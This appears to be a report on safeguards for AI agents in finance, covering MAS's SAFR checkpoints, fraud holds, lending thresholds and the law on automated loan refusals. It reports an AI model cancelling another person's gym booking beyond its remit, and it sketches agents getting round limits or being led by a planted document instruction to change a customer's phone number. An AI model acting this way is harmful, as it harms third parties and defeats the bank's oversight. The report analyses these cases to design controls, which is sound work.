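Observing an action also takes staff time. If the agent placed holds in a tenth of the 115,900 flagged cases, staff would have 11,590 more holds to monitor each day. Spending one minute on each would take 24 analysts a full shift. A bank would more likely check a sample or use software to look for unusual patterns. Most affected customers would then have no person looking at their hold unless they complained.

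### The four outcomes for a small loan

Suppose a lender allows an agent to approve loans of up to $5,000 that meet its credit policy, but requires a person to decide on every refusal. The agent automatically approves a $3,000 loan for someone with a verified income and a good repayment record. If the applicant meets the policy but changed jobs last month, the software may let the approval proceed and flag it for a credit officer. The officer should review it before the lender pays out, because the lender may struggle to get the money back afterwards.

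An application for $12,000 goes to a person because it exceeds the agent's limit. Any application the agent would refuse also goes to a person, even one for $500. In SAFR, "deny" means blocking the agent's request, not refusing the applicant. If the agent tries to pay an approved loan into an account in somebody else's name, the checkpoint denies the payment. A person then has to find out whether this is fraud or a typing error, and the applicant may still get the loan.

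The lender can let the agent approve loans because mistaken approvals eventually show up as missed payments. The lender can count these mistakes and lower the agent's limit in response, which it can't do with mistaken refusals. The arrangement also saves staff time. If the lender receives 1,000 small applications a day and the agent approves 700, people decide on the other 300. At ten minutes each, that takes 50 hours instead of 167.

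The lender must define a refusal carefully, though. An agent that may not refuse a $5,000 loan could offer $500 or charge a much higher interest rate, and the software would record an approval. The agent could also keep asking for documents until the applicant gives up. The lender could therefore require a person to approve any offer worse than what the applicant requested, and to take over any application still open after a few days.

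### A rule that names the person who must approve

*A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (Raghav, Pandi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar check for companies in general. Its five authors all work at SuperAgentX AI. Like SAFR, UPA keeps the rules outside the agent, but it expresses the result of the check differently.

Each request has four parts: who is asking, what action they want, what it would affect, and the circumstances. For a freeze, these could be the fraud agent, "block", the customer's account, and a recent password change from a new device. The software compares the request with the company's policies and returns two things, which the paper writes as

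Eval(q, Π) = (d, Γ)

Here *q* is the request and Π is the set of policies. The result is a decision *d* and a set of obligations Γ, which are the further steps those policies require. Obligations can include human approval, a notification, a compliance check or an entry in the audit log.

Under a banking policy of this kind, the fraud agent could request a block on an account, but the software would attach an obligation that a fraud officer approve it before it takes effect. The policy could add a second obligation to record the officer's reasons. SAFR's "escalate" would also send the block to a person, but a list of obligations makes it easier to state which person must approve and what else has to happen. A general customer-service employee could then not approve the block in the fraud officer's absence.

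Raghav and colleagues also want the central check to be deterministic, so the same request under the same policies always gets the same answer. That makes the check easier to test than a language model. However, their design lets separate tools supply risk scores and detect threats, and a wrong risk score would still produce a wrong answer every time. Banks would not have to invent the whole mechanism, because the basic technique is older than AI agents. They cite XACML, a 2005 standard for access rules that already included obligations.

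### What the pilots cover

SAFR has no legal force, and Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS publishes agentic AI safeguards for financial institutions* (2026) says it is not regulatory guidance or a statement of what supervisors expect, and does not anticipate either. Charltons Quantum still advises firms to assume that inspectors will ask about it, noting that MAS's earlier work on AI, starting with principles on fairness and accountability in 2018, began as voluntary guidance and now shapes its conversations with firms. This is a consultancy's prediction, and MAS has not announced such a change.

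Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS publishes white paper on safeguards for AI agents in finance* (2026) summarises three areas where industry members have applied SAFR. In payments and treasury (managing a company's cash), agents can carry out routine transactions within set mandates. In wealth management, they review documents and write structured assessments. In client engagement, they produce insights about clients and draft material for staff. Fintech News Singapore lists examples from Mastercard, Ant International, Visa, Circle, OCBC and Bank of Singapore, and Manulife.

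None of the three areas is account freezing or consumer lending, although Boksic reports that the white paper lists credit assessment and compliance triage as possible applications. The payments work comes closest to testing agents that act, because the other two areas mainly involve agents that read and write. Unlike a company affected by a mistaken treasury transfer, a customer whose account is frozen never agreed to an agent's mandate. The law firms' summaries describe the benefits as efficiency and consistency but give no figures for how often the checkpoint blocked an action, escalated one or let a mistake through.

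In November 2026, MAS's managing director, Chia Der Jiun, said one lesson from SAFR's first phase was that agents with more discretion and more impact need stronger controls, according to The Straits Times' *Don’t give AI agents your financial accounts login details*. The next phase mainly concerns agents that customers send to their banks, with trials planned in corporate treasury and payments, so it won't provide the missing evidence on freezes and loans.

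Banks elsewhere in the region may also be some way from giving agents such authority. Bryan Keasberry of Fenergo, which sells compliance software, told The Business Times (*How banks in Singapore put agentic AI to work*) that many banks still run AI pilots in controlled environments. He expects more difficulty where an agent's output affects a customer's risk rating or the outcome of a background check.

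### What the limits can miss

A limit covers only the actions its designers anticipated. SC Media describes a man in Melbourne who asked his personal AI assistant to move him up the waiting list for a gym class. The assistant discovered that the booking system didn't check who was cancelling a reservation. It cancelled the place of the person ahead of him, which moved him from fourth to third, and then couldn't undo the cancellation. Nobody had told the assistant to remove other members, but nothing in the system prevented it. A fraud agent barred from freezing accounts could still set a customer's daily spending limit to zero, with almost the same effect.

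Proponents reply that a bank should list what an agent may do and block everything else. Charltons Quantum describes actions outside the mandate as "structurally unavailable rather than merely prohibited". An agent without permission to change spending limits can't set one to zero, even if no one foresaw that workaround. The SC Media commentary adds that the bank's own systems must enforce the limits, because a warning on a screen doesn't stop a program that never uses the screen. This approach works well against actions the bank never permitted, but less well when the agent needs an action for one purpose and uses it for another. If the agent may lower spending limits after a card theft, the bank also has to restrict how low the agent can set them and for how long.

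Many small actions can also add up to one that the bank would never have allowed. An agent limited to 12-hour holds could keep renewing the same hold for a week. It could also hold each payment as it comes in, leaving the customer unable to use the account even though nobody had approved a freeze. In lending, 200 loans of $5,000 to members of the same fraud ring could each pass the check but would together cost the lender $1 million.

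Checks should cover the whole sequence of actions as well as each one. Visual Summary's *Runtime Governance for Agentic AI*, which summarises a paper on AI risk in financial services, makes this case against filters that examine only single steps. A bank could count the hours an agent has held a customer's payments that week and escalate the next hold once the total reaches 24. It could also limit the agent's total lending per day. If a change in the format of an employer's payroll file leads the agent to hold 3,000 salaries, a cap of 200 holds an hour across all customers would prevent most of the damage.

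However, a cap of 200 holds would also stop the agent partway through its response to a real attack on 3,000 accounts. And the lender can add up the loans to a fraud ring only if it knows that the borrowers are connected. Checking sequences works well for repeated actions on one account, but depends on good detection when the actions are spread across many accounts.

Finally, limits can go out of date when an agent gains tools. Tech Policy Press' *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale* points to the growth in tools that let agents edit files, run code or carry out financial transactions directly. Suppose a bank allows its fraud agent to release a payment once the customer has confirmed it with a code sent by text message. That limit is reasonable until engineers give the agent a tool for updating customers' phone numbers. A thief could then plant an instruction in a document that gets the agent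 to replace the customer's number with the thief's, and use the code to confirm a stolen payment. The rule on releasing payments would not have changed, but it would no longer protect the customer.

Certavixx Technologies, in its response to the Financial Stability Board's consultation, argues that controls should apply to the whole system, including the model, its tools, its permissions and the points where people decide. On that view, adding the new phone-number tool creates a different system, which the bank has to assess again. SAFR's registry could help enforce this if each entry listed the agent's approved tools and the checkpoint refused requests from an agent whose tools no longer matched. The bank would also have to examine how the new tool works with the old ones, which takes longer than checking the new tool alone. If engineers add tools every week, the bank must either keep reassessing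 the agent or make the engineers wait.

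## The case for stopping money first and reviewing afterwards

A bolder argument for letting machines act in fraud work is based on speed. On this view, a bank's software should stop a suspicious payment at once, and a person should check afterwards whether that was right. The software will stop many honest payments, but the bank can release them later, and it often can't recover a payment it has already sent.

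### How fast the money goes

Euro-area banks have had to settle instant transfers within ten seconds since October 2025, according to European Business Magazine's *Europe’s €4.2 Billion Fraud Problem*. An analyst can't open a case file or phone the customer in that time, and the thief can then send the money on through other accounts. The EU's banking authority (EBA, 2024) found notably higher fraud rates for instant payments than for ordinary transfers in data for 2022.

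Jagtiani, Rau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Enabled Fraud Is On the Rise*, argue that banks' main weakness is now slow responses rather than inaccurate models. Jagtiani works at the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, but the article does not represent the Fed's views. In older wire frauds, they report, criminals typically spent two or three days exchanging emails with a victim before any money moved. With faked voices and video, the whole attack often takes less than 90 minutes. They want banks to use AI to identify doubtful payments early and slow them down, so that a person has time to judge them.

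Jagtiani and colleagues propose a short delay. Software would block a payment on a high-risk signal, and staff would phone the requester on a number already on file, which adds about three minutes. The target is a decision in under 15 minutes, although verifying some legitimate high-value payments may take 15 to 20. The proposal would also let the bank's chief compliance officer veto any automation that involves customers' money. The article therefore supports automatic holds much better than automatic freezes.

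Newer figures contradict some of their evidence. They cite a 2% fall in 2024 in UK losses from authorised push payment (APP) fraud, in which a criminal tricks the customer into sending the money, and credit it partly to systems that interrupt payments. But the *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026), from the British banking trade body UK Finance, now shows APP losses rising from £459.7 million in 2023 to £484.0 million in 2024 and £576.4 million in 2025. Banks may still have stopped more of these payments than before, if criminals attempted more. UK Finance does publish the share stopped for unauthorised fraud, in which the criminal makes the payment, as in the earlier example of the $4,800 transfer. Banks stopped 70p of every £1 that criminals tried to take this way in 2025, but that figure doesn't count the honest payments they also stopped.

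Recovery figures support the argument more firmly. A team at the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) asks receiving banks to freeze money that victims have sent to fraudsters. The IC3's *Domestic Financial Fraud Kill Chain (D-FFKC) Process* reports that the team handled 3,574 domestic cases in 2025, with losses of $833 million, and that banks froze $507 million (61%) of that money. Security Point Break (2026), a cybersecurity news site, gives the team's overall total as $679 million frozen out of $1.16 billion.

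Some money can be recovered after it has left, but the team takes only cases that meet its criteria, and the average domestic case involved about $233,000. Victims lost over $17.7 billion to cyber-enabled fraud in 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Over $17bn Lost to Cyber Fraud in the Last Year, Warns FBI*, and $679 million is less than 4% of that. Businesses also seem to be recovering less. Jagtiani and colleagues cite a survey in which only 22% of organisations recovered at least three quarters of the money they lost to payment fraud in 2024, down from 41% a year earlier.

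British figures for money returned to fraud victims overstate how much is recovered from fraudsters. UK Finance reports that victims of APP fraud got back £354.3 million in 2025, about 61% of the losses, and that the share rose to 65% in the first half of 2026, according to The Paypers' *UK Finance*. These sums combine money recovered from the fraudster's account with refunds that banks paid themselves, which leave the stolen money with the thief. Since October 2024, the UK's Payment Systems Regulator (PSR) has required banks to refund many victims, and in the first year victims got back 88% of the losses that the rules cover, according to the PSR's *2024 APP scam performance data* (2026).

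### How strong the suspicion has to be

A bank can work out when stopping a payment is worthwhile. Let *p* be the probability that the payment is fraudulent, *L* the loss if a fraudulent payment goes out, and *C* the cost of stopping an honest one. Letting the payment go has an expected cost of *pL*. Stopping it has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*C*, because the stop does harm only if the payment was honest. The bank should therefore stop the payment when

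pL > (1 − p)C

which rearranges to

p > C / (C + L)

Suppose a fraud would cause a $5,000 loss, and a short hold costs an honest customer and the bank $50 in trouble and staff time. A hold is then worthwhile if the probability of fraud is above 50/5,050, or about 1%. A freeze does more harm and might cost $1,000, which raises the threshold to 1,000/6,000, or about 16.7%. The bank can therefore accept up to 100 wrongful holds for each fraud it stops, but only five wrongful freezes.

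These amounts are illustrative, and the threshold depends heavily on the size of the loss. The table keeps the same two costs, in pounds, and replaces the $5,000 with average losses per case calculated from UK Finance's figures for 2025.

| Type of scam | Average loss | Hold if *p* is above | Freeze if *p* is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase (goods that never arrive) | £671 | 6.9% | 59.8% |
| Criminal poses as police or bank staff | £9,225 | 0.5% | 9.8% |
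| Investment | £14,873 | 0.3% | 6.3% |
| Criminal poses as the victim's chief executive | about £28,000 | 0.2% | 3.4% |

A bank that treated every suspicion alike would hold too many small purchases or too few large transfers. But the average losses are for whole cases, which often include several payments. The average romance scam involves 9.7 payments and costs about £6,200, or about £640 per payment. A bank that considers only the first payment will underestimate how much a hold could save.

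The thresholds rise if the bank expects to recover some of the money. Expecting to get back 60% of a stolen $5,000 cuts the loss to $2,000 and raises the thresholds to 2.4% for a hold and 33.3% for a freeze.

### What a typical alert justifies

To apply the rule, the bank needs to know how likely a flagged payment is to be fraudulent. Suppose one in a thousand payments is fraudulent, as in the earlier example, but the system now detects 90% of the fraud and wrongly flags 1% of honest payments. Out of a million payments, it will correctly flag 900 and wrongly flag 9,990, so only 8.3% of flagged payments are fraudulent. That is well above the 1% needed for a hold but well below the 16.7% needed for a freeze.

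If the bank holds all 10,890 payments, it prevents $4.5 million in losses and imposes about $500,000 in costs on honest payments. If it freezes all the accounts instead, using the same model and alerts, it still prevents $4.5 million in losses but does almost $10 million of harm. The system would have to cut its false-positive rate from 1% to below 0.45% before the average alert justified a freeze.

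These numbers are also illustrative, and real fraud is often rarer. UK Finance counted 409,533 fraudulent payments in authorised push payment (APP) cases in 2023 that went through Faster Payments, the UK's instant transfer system. The *State of the Industry Report* (2025) by CMSPI, a payments consultancy, puts the total number of Faster Payments that year at 4.5 billion. That is about one fraudulent payment in 11,000, roughly a tenth of the rate in the example, though it excludes unauthorised transfers.

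At a fraud rate of 0.01%, the same system would raise 90 correct alerts and 9,999 false ones, so only 0.9% of alerts would be fraud. Even at $50 per hold, holding them all would cost about $500,000 and prevent only $450,000 in losses.

However, the bank can choose to hold only the flagged payments whose probability of fraud is above the threshold, such as a large transfer to a new recipient minutes after a password change, and let the rest through. Any claim that automatic holds are worthwhile should include the bank's fraud rate and false-positive rate, because a system that works well at one bank could do more harm than good at another.

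### A hold first, then a decision on the freeze

The rule helps show when a person should approve an action beforehand and when they can do so afterwards. A more accurate model makes it safer to let software act alone, but it also matters how much harm the action could do and how easily the bank can undo it. If a hold has to wait ten minutes for approval, the payment may be gone by then. Once the hold is in place, waiting ten minutes for approval of a freeze does much less harm.

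In the $4,800 transfer example, an analyst would phone the customer during the hold. If the customer says she never ordered the payment, the probability of fraud rises far above 16.7% and the analyst can freeze the account. The freeze is then based on the call, which gives the analyst information the model didn't have.

A phone call is less useful when a scammer has tricked the customer into making the payment. UK Finance notes that people who believe in an investment are likely to go ahead despite warnings. The analyst has to ask what the payment is for and check the answer, which takes longer than asking whether the customer made it.

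Sometimes the bank can't wait for a review before freezing the account either, because a thief who is still logged in can try another payment. Since the hold already protects the first $5,000, the bank should judge the freeze by what the thief could still take. Suppose a mistaken freeze costs $1,000. If $500 remains in the account, freezing it is worthwhile only when the probability of fraud is above 66.7%. If $20,000 remains, the threshold falls to 4.8%, and even the average alert in the first example justifies an immediate freeze. The bank might do better to block only payments to new recipients until an analyst arrives, which would stop most of what a thief would try but still let the customer's rent go out.

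The speed argument is also weaker for AI agents than for automation in general. An agent that reads the account history, looks up the recipient and considers the results may well need more than ten seconds, whereas banks' existing scoring models and rules can place the hold in time. The agent becomes useful during the hold, when it can gather evidence and get honest payments released sooner. If it cuts the average hold from four hours to ten minutes, each false positive does less harm, so the bank can justify acting on weaker suspicions.

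### Costs that the rule leaves out

The formula uses a single cost for a wrongful hold, but the harm grows the longer the hold lasts. Suppose a wrongful hold costs $50 at first and another $200 for each day without a review. After three days the total is $650 and the threshold is 11.5%, above the average alert's 8.3%. On these numbers, the bank can justify holding the average flagged payment only if it expects to review the payment within two days. The law may set a tighter limit. Wells Fargo and Bank of America have both faced US enforcement action over accounts that automated fraud filters froze.

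A bank that stops payments first therefore needs enough staff to review them soon afterwards. If it handles a million payments a day and holds 10,890 of them, it would need about 227 analysts to review them at ten minutes each. With only 100 analysts, the backlog would grow by more than 6,000 payments a day, and some customers would soon be waiting for days.

An average cost can also hide severe harm to a few people. Suppose the bank holds payments from 100 honest customers. For 95 of them the hold costs $10, because they pay from another account. The other five have no other account and miss their rent, which costs them $810 each. The average is still $50, but for those five the threshold should be 13.9%, not 1%. The bank often can't tell who they are, because it doesn't see accounts elsewhere. But it can tell customers immediately that it has held a payment, offer a phone number that a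 person answers, and review urgent cases first.

Banks may also apply the rule unfairly by counting only their own costs and not their customers'. Customers across the European Economic Area bore around 85% of credit-transfer fraud losses in 2024, according to Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus maintains low payment fraud levels despite rising European risk* (2025). If a wrongful hold costs $50, a bank that counted only its own 15% of a $5,000 loss, or $750, would hold a payment only when the chance of fraud was above 6.25%, and would let through payments it should have stopped. A British bank that has to refund the victim has the opposite incentive, because it bears most of the loss from fraud while the honest customer bears most of the cost of a wrongful hold. If it counted only $10 of that $50, it would hold payments once the chance of fraud reached 0.2%.

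Finally, fraudsters adapt to banks' controls in other ways than keeping payments just under a limit. The EBA says that new types of fraud often target payments exempt from the EU's strong authentication rules, or get customers to authenticate the payment themselves. Britain has seen a similar shift. Scams that divert a payment meant for someone else, such as a solicitor, fell from over half of APP losses in 2020 to just under a quarter in 2025. Losses from scams in which the victim intends to pay the fraudster, for example for a fake investment, rose 35% in 2025. UK Finance says better bank security is pushing criminals towards manipulating victims. It has an interest in that explanation, because it wants technology and telecoms companies to help pay for fraud prevention.

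A fraud probability estimated from last year's cases may be too low for this year's frauds. Using several models doesn't solve the problem if they were all trained on the same history. Jagtiani and colleagues suggest treating disagreement between models as a reason to slow a payment and bring in a person. If one model estimates the risk at 0.2% and another at 5%, the bank would hold the payment while an analyst finds out why they differ.

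### Why a loan refusal can wait

The argument for speed doesn't apply to refusing a loan. A suspicious payment leaves the bank unless somebody stops it, but a lender keeps the loan money until it pays it out. If an agent suspects that an applicant's payslips are false, it can leave the application pending until a credit officer has looked at them. This has the same effect as a hold on a payment, so refusing the applicant a few hours sooner wouldn't protect any more money.

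A wrongful refusal usually costs the applicant more than a delay does. Suppose a few hours' wait costs the applicant $20 and a wrongful refusal costs $2,000. Leaving aside staff time, having a person read every proposed refusal is worthwhile if it corrects more than one in 100 of them.

Some lending decisions resemble payments because money is about to leave. Examples are the payout to an account in somebody else's name, described earlier, and a thief drawing on a customer's existing credit line. An agent should be able to stop the money immediately in both cases and let a person review them afterwards.

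## Whether the law requires a person to decide on a loan

The EU, the UK and the US all let lenders refuse some loans without a person approving the refusal first. EU law is the strictest, because it forbids fully automated refusals unless an exception applies. UK law now allows most of them if the applicant can have a person review the refusal afterwards. US federal law requires the lender to give specific reasons for a refusal, but doesn't require a person to make the decision.

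Suppose a nurse applies for a loan of 8,000, in euros, pounds or dollars, to buy a car. She changed jobs in the middle of last month, so her latest payslip covers only two weeks. The lender's agent takes it for a full month's pay and concludes that she can't afford the repayments. The lender could have set up the last step in any of these ways:

- The agent recommends a refusal, and a clerk who always agrees sends it.
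- The agent recommends a refusal, and an underwriter opens the payslips and works out the nurse's income before deciding.
- The agent refuses the loan and sends the letter by itself.

### The EU's prohibition and its exceptions

The main EU rule is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) treated Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so a lender can break it even if no applicant objects.

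There are three exceptions. A lender may automate the decision if doing so is necessary to enter into or perform a contract with the applicant, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the applicant has given explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the applicant must at least be able to express her view, contest the decision and have a person at the lender intervene, though all of this can happen after the lender has refused the loan.

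The contract exception fits lending best, but it applies only if the automated decision is "necessary" for the contract, which is a strict test. Under guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities revised in 2018, automation isn't necessary if a less intrusive method would work, though the number of cases can make routine human involvement impractical. The lender in the earlier example needed only six or seven people to handle the applications its agent didn't approve, so it would struggle to argue that nobody could read its refusals. Consent is also doubtful if the applicant has no other way to apply, because the GDPR requires people to give it freely.

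National law can authorise automated decisions, but only with safeguards, and it can't override the GDPR's general principles. The German court that referred the SCHUFA case had serious doubts about Germany's law, which regulated how companies used credit scores but not how agencies produced them.

Article 22 sets even stricter rules for sensitive data, such as information on health, religion or trade union membership. An agent that reads six months of bank statements may well find union dues, gifts to a church and payments to a clinic. A lender may not base an automated decision on such data unless the applicant has explicitly consented or a law allows it for reasons of substantial public interest. The lender therefore needs to control both which documents the agent can open and which parts of them it uses.

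The European Commission has proposed changing Article 22. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objects that the article would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. Member states seem to have resisted the change, since an early text from the Council, where their governments negotiate, appeared to drop it, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced an agreed position on the wider package on 21 October. However, talks with the European Parliament could begin only once the Parliament had settled its own position, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*. In December 2026, lenders therefore still have to follow the existing Article 22.

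### When a recommendation counts as the decision

The SCHUFA judgment makes it risky for a lender to assume that a refusal falls outside Article 22 because a clerk clicked to confirm it. A lender might draw that conclusion from the Irish Data Protection Commission's *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling*, which describes processing as automated where it happens "without human intervention".

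The case concerned a woman, OQ, who failed to get a loan after the German credit agency SCHUFA passed on negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what information it held about her. It told her the score and outlined its methods, but refused to reveal the factors and their weights, saying they were trade secrets. It also argued that its customers, such as banks, made the actual decisions.

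The CJEU applied three conditions: there must be a decision, it must be based solely on automated processing, and it must have legal or similarly significant effects. The Court read "decision" broadly enough to include the calculation of a score. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA calculated the score automatically. The German court had found that banks refused consumers' loan applications in almost all cases where the score was insufficient. The Court concluded that the score was itself an automated decision because the lender "draws strongly" on it.

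The Court's main concern was a gap in legal protection. If the score were only a preparatory step, SCHUFA would not have to explain it because it had not made the decision, and the bank generally couldn't explain it because it didn't have the information. Verfassungsblog (2023), a blog on constitutional law, points out that SCHUFA produced the score automatically, but that it was less clear that the score was a decision, and the Court relied on the German court's description of how lenders used it. A score that lenders treated as one consideration among many might not qualify.

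The Court did not rule on a clerk who approves the proposals of the lender's own agent. The information gap is smaller in that situation, since the lender controls the agent and can keep its records. But the Court also warned against readings that would let companies circumvent Article 22, and a lender could do so easily if employing a clerk who always agreed were enough to avoid it. The safest assumption is that the refusal of the nurse's loan is an automated decision if the clerk merely passes it on.

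The SCHUFA judgment may also cause trouble for a careful underwriter, because she will seldom overturn the proposals of an agent that is usually right. If she accepts 98% of its proposed refusals, that could look like the "almost all cases" in the judgment. She differs from the clerk because she opened the payslips and calculated the income herself, so the refusal rests on her own assessment. The lender needs evidence that she did this, because the GDPR requires it to be able to demonstrate compliance.

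An agent might determine the outcome without recommending anything. Suppose it misreads the nurse's payslip and enters a monthly income of €1,400, and the underwriter, who never opens the payslip, applies a minimum of €2,000. The underwriter formally refuses the loan, but the agent's mistake decided the case. On the Court's reasoning, Article 22 might still cover the agent's work even if the lender calls it "document processing".

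### The explanation the lender owes

An applicant who can't find out why the lender refused her has little chance of contesting the refusal. Article 15 of the GDPR therefore gives people subject to automated decisions a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The CJEU explained what that phrase means in its 2025 judgment on Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a company that assesses creditworthiness.

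An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of the company's automated assessment. According to the CJEU, the information she was given, including her score, showed very good credit standing, although the actual profiling had led to her being treated as not creditworthy. An expert appointed by the Austrian court wanted the company to disclose the personal data it had used, its formula, the value it gave each factor and the ranges within which different data received the same value. He also wanted a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check whether the company had applied the same rule to everyone.

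The Court interpreted the right as covering all relevant information about the procedure and principles used to reach the result, in a concise and intelligible form. Thomas Helbing's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria* summarises this as an explanation rather than disclosure of the algorithm. A formula that the applicant can't understand isn't enough. The Court suggested that it might help to tell her how different personal data would have changed the result. According to the legal commentary site Mondaq, a company that claims some of the information is a trade secret must give it to the supervisory authority or a court, which decides how much the applicant may see.

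A useful explanation for the nurse would be that the agent took her monthly income to be €1,400 and would have proposed approval at €2,000. She could see the mistake immediately and send her employment contract. A description of the agent's language model would not help her. The lender also has to explain what happened in her case, so it needs a record of the figures and rules the agent actually used.

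### A right to human review even when a person decided

Article 18 of the EU's new consumer credit law, *Directive (EU) 2023/2225* (2023), gives consumers a right to human intervention whenever the assessment of their creditworthiness "involves the use of automated processing of personal data". The assessment doesn't have to be solely automated, so the right applies whether a clerk, an underwriter or an AI agent refused the loan.

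The applicant can ask for a clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision. She can also give the lender her own view and ask it to review both the assessment and the decision. If the lender refuses the loan, it must tell her without delay that the assessment used automated processing, that she has a right to a human assessment, and how she can contest the decision.

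The directive does not require a person to decide before the refusal. It also does not replace Article 22, so a lender whose agent refuses a loan on its own has to comply with both.

The same article limits what information an agent may use. The lender must base its assessment on relevant and accurate information about the applicant's finances and verify it where necessary. It may not use the sensitive data described above or rely on social networks as an external source. An agent with a web search tool could easily break this rule by looking up an applicant's posts to confirm where she works, even if its instructions never mention social media. Blocking the agent's access to such sites would be safer.

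Regulation Tomorrow (2023) reports that member states had to adopt national laws by 20 November 2025 and apply them from 20 November 2026. According to Bandini (2023), in *European Union*, the previous directive ended on the later date but still governs agreements made before then. In a country that missed the deadline, the nurse may have to wait for the national law, because a consumer normally can't enforce a directive directly against a private lender. The new directive also excludes mortgages, so someone refused a home loan would have to rely on the GDPR and other laws.

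### What the AI Act will add

The EU's AI Act classifies systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, but exempts systems used to detect financial fraud. Article 14 will require companies that develop high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, guard against automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Article 26 will require companies that use high-risk systems, including lenders, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A lender that builds its own agent will have both sets of duties.

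These duties do not require a person to approve each refusal. For some systems that identify people by their faces or other physical features, the Act does require two people to separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, but it has no similar rule for credit. A lender could arguably meet these duties by having trained staff monitor the agent's refusals, examine a sample and stop the agent when something goes wrong, though it would still have to satisfy Article 22 of the GDPR.

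Still, a log of approvals from a clerk who always agrees would be poor evidence of oversight. If the clerk has no training in reading payslips and no time to open them, the lender has not assigned a competent person.

None of these duties applies to credit systems yet. The Council gave final approval to changes in the Act on 29 June 2026, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), and the duties for credit systems now start on 2 December 2027. Until then, the GDPR and the national laws that implement the credit directive matter more.

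### The UK allows automated refusals with safeguards

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which have applied since February 2026. Eduverse's *Automated individual decision-making* compares the two versions. The UK no longer has a general ban on automated decisions. A lender can let an agent refuse the nurse's loan without having to prove that this is necessary for a contract, but it must provide safeguards.

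*Automated individual decision-making*, the part of the UK GDPR that contains the new articles, also defines when the safeguards apply. A decision is based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone judging whether involvement is meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision results from profiling. This makes it hard for a lender to rely on the clerk, because a click that never changes the result is unlikely to count as meaningful involvement.

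In guidance written for the old Article 22, the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, said reviewers must weigh and interpret the system's recommendation, consider other relevant factors, and have the authority and competence to go against it. The underwriter who recalculates the nurse's income meets all of these requirements. The clerk might have the formal authority to disagree but never uses it. The new law also lets ministers specify in regulations what counts as meaningful involvement, so the test could become stricter or looser without another act of parliament.

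If a refusal is automated, a British lender must tell the applicant about it and let her make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the decision. The EU requires very similar safeguards, but a lender there also needs an exception for an automated refusal to be lawful, whereas a British lender doesn't need one for most automated refusals.

The UK still prohibits fully automated decisions based even partly on sensitive data, with narrow exceptions. If the agent refuses the nurse partly because her bank statements show frequent payments to a clinic, the lender can no longer rely on the general permission for automated decisions.

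UK courts may consider the SCHUFA and Dun & Bradstreet judgments but don't have to follow them, because the CJEU issued both after the UK left the EU. It is therefore less certain in the UK that a credit agency's score can itself be the automated decision. This uncertainty matters less when the agent and the clerk work for the same lender, because the statute's test is already whether the person's involvement is meaningful.

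### The US requires reasons, not a human decision

In the US, neither the Equal Credit Opportunity Act nor Regulation B, which implements it, requires a person to decide on a loan. These are the main federal rules, and they prohibit discrimination in lending and require the adverse action notice. Regulation B recognises statistical credit scoring systems. Its official commentary also discusses "automatic denial", in which a single factor such as a bankruptcy leads to a refusal and the lender must disclose that factor. This implies that a lender can refuse a loan without a person making the decision.

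The lender generally has 30 days from receiving a complete application to notify the applicant of its decision. If it refuses, it must either give its specific reasons or tell the applicant she can request them within 60 days. Citing only internal policies or a failure to reach a qualifying score is not enough. The reasons must be the real ones, and must relate to the factors that the scoring system scored or, if a person judged the application, that the person reviewed.

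An agent can make it harder to give the true reason for a refusal. Suppose it reads payslips, bank statements and an employer's letter, then writes a paragraph recommending refusal. The paragraph may sound specific without describing what determined the outcome. If the underwriter refuses the loan for a different reason, the notice must give her reason, not the agent's. A lender that automatically copies the agent's paragraph into the notice could break the rule even though a person made the decision.

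The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which writes Regulation B, stated in Circular 2022-03 that lenders may not use complex algorithms if this prevents them from giving specific and accurate reasons. It added in Circular 2023-03 that a lender can't just tick the closest reason on the bureau's sample form if it doesn't reflect the actual one. The bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents in May 2025, so a lender should confirm that both circulars are still in effect before citing them. Withdrawing a circular would not remove the duty to give specific reasons, because a circular only interprets the law.

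The nurse's notice might give the reason as insufficient income for the amount requested. This is one of the reasons on the sample form, and it accurately describes the factor behind the refusal, but she wouldn't learn from it that the agent misread her payslip. Even if she works this out and calls the lender, the federal rules don't give her a right to have a person reconsider. If the refusal relied on a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act lets her get a free copy and dispute errors with the credit bureau. That wouldn't help here, because the mistake was in the lender's reading of her payslip.

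Some states have tried to go further. Colorado's 2024 AI law would have entitled people refused a loan by a high-risk system to the reasons, a chance to correct their data and an appeal, with human review if technically feasible. It also treated a bank as compliant if its supervisors' existing rules on such systems were at least as strict. Lawmakers postponed the law's start from February to June 2026 and then took up a narrower replacement, so a lender there needs to check which version applies and from when. California's rules on automated decisions cover lending and apply to businesses from 1 January 2027, but the state's privacy law exempts data covered by the federal financial privacy law, including most of what a bank collects for a personal loan.

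### The same refusal under each design

The table shows what each legal system requires in December 2026 when the lender refuses the nurse a loan. The EU entries assume that her country has implemented the credit directive.

| Design | EU | UK | US (federal law) |
|---|---|---|---|
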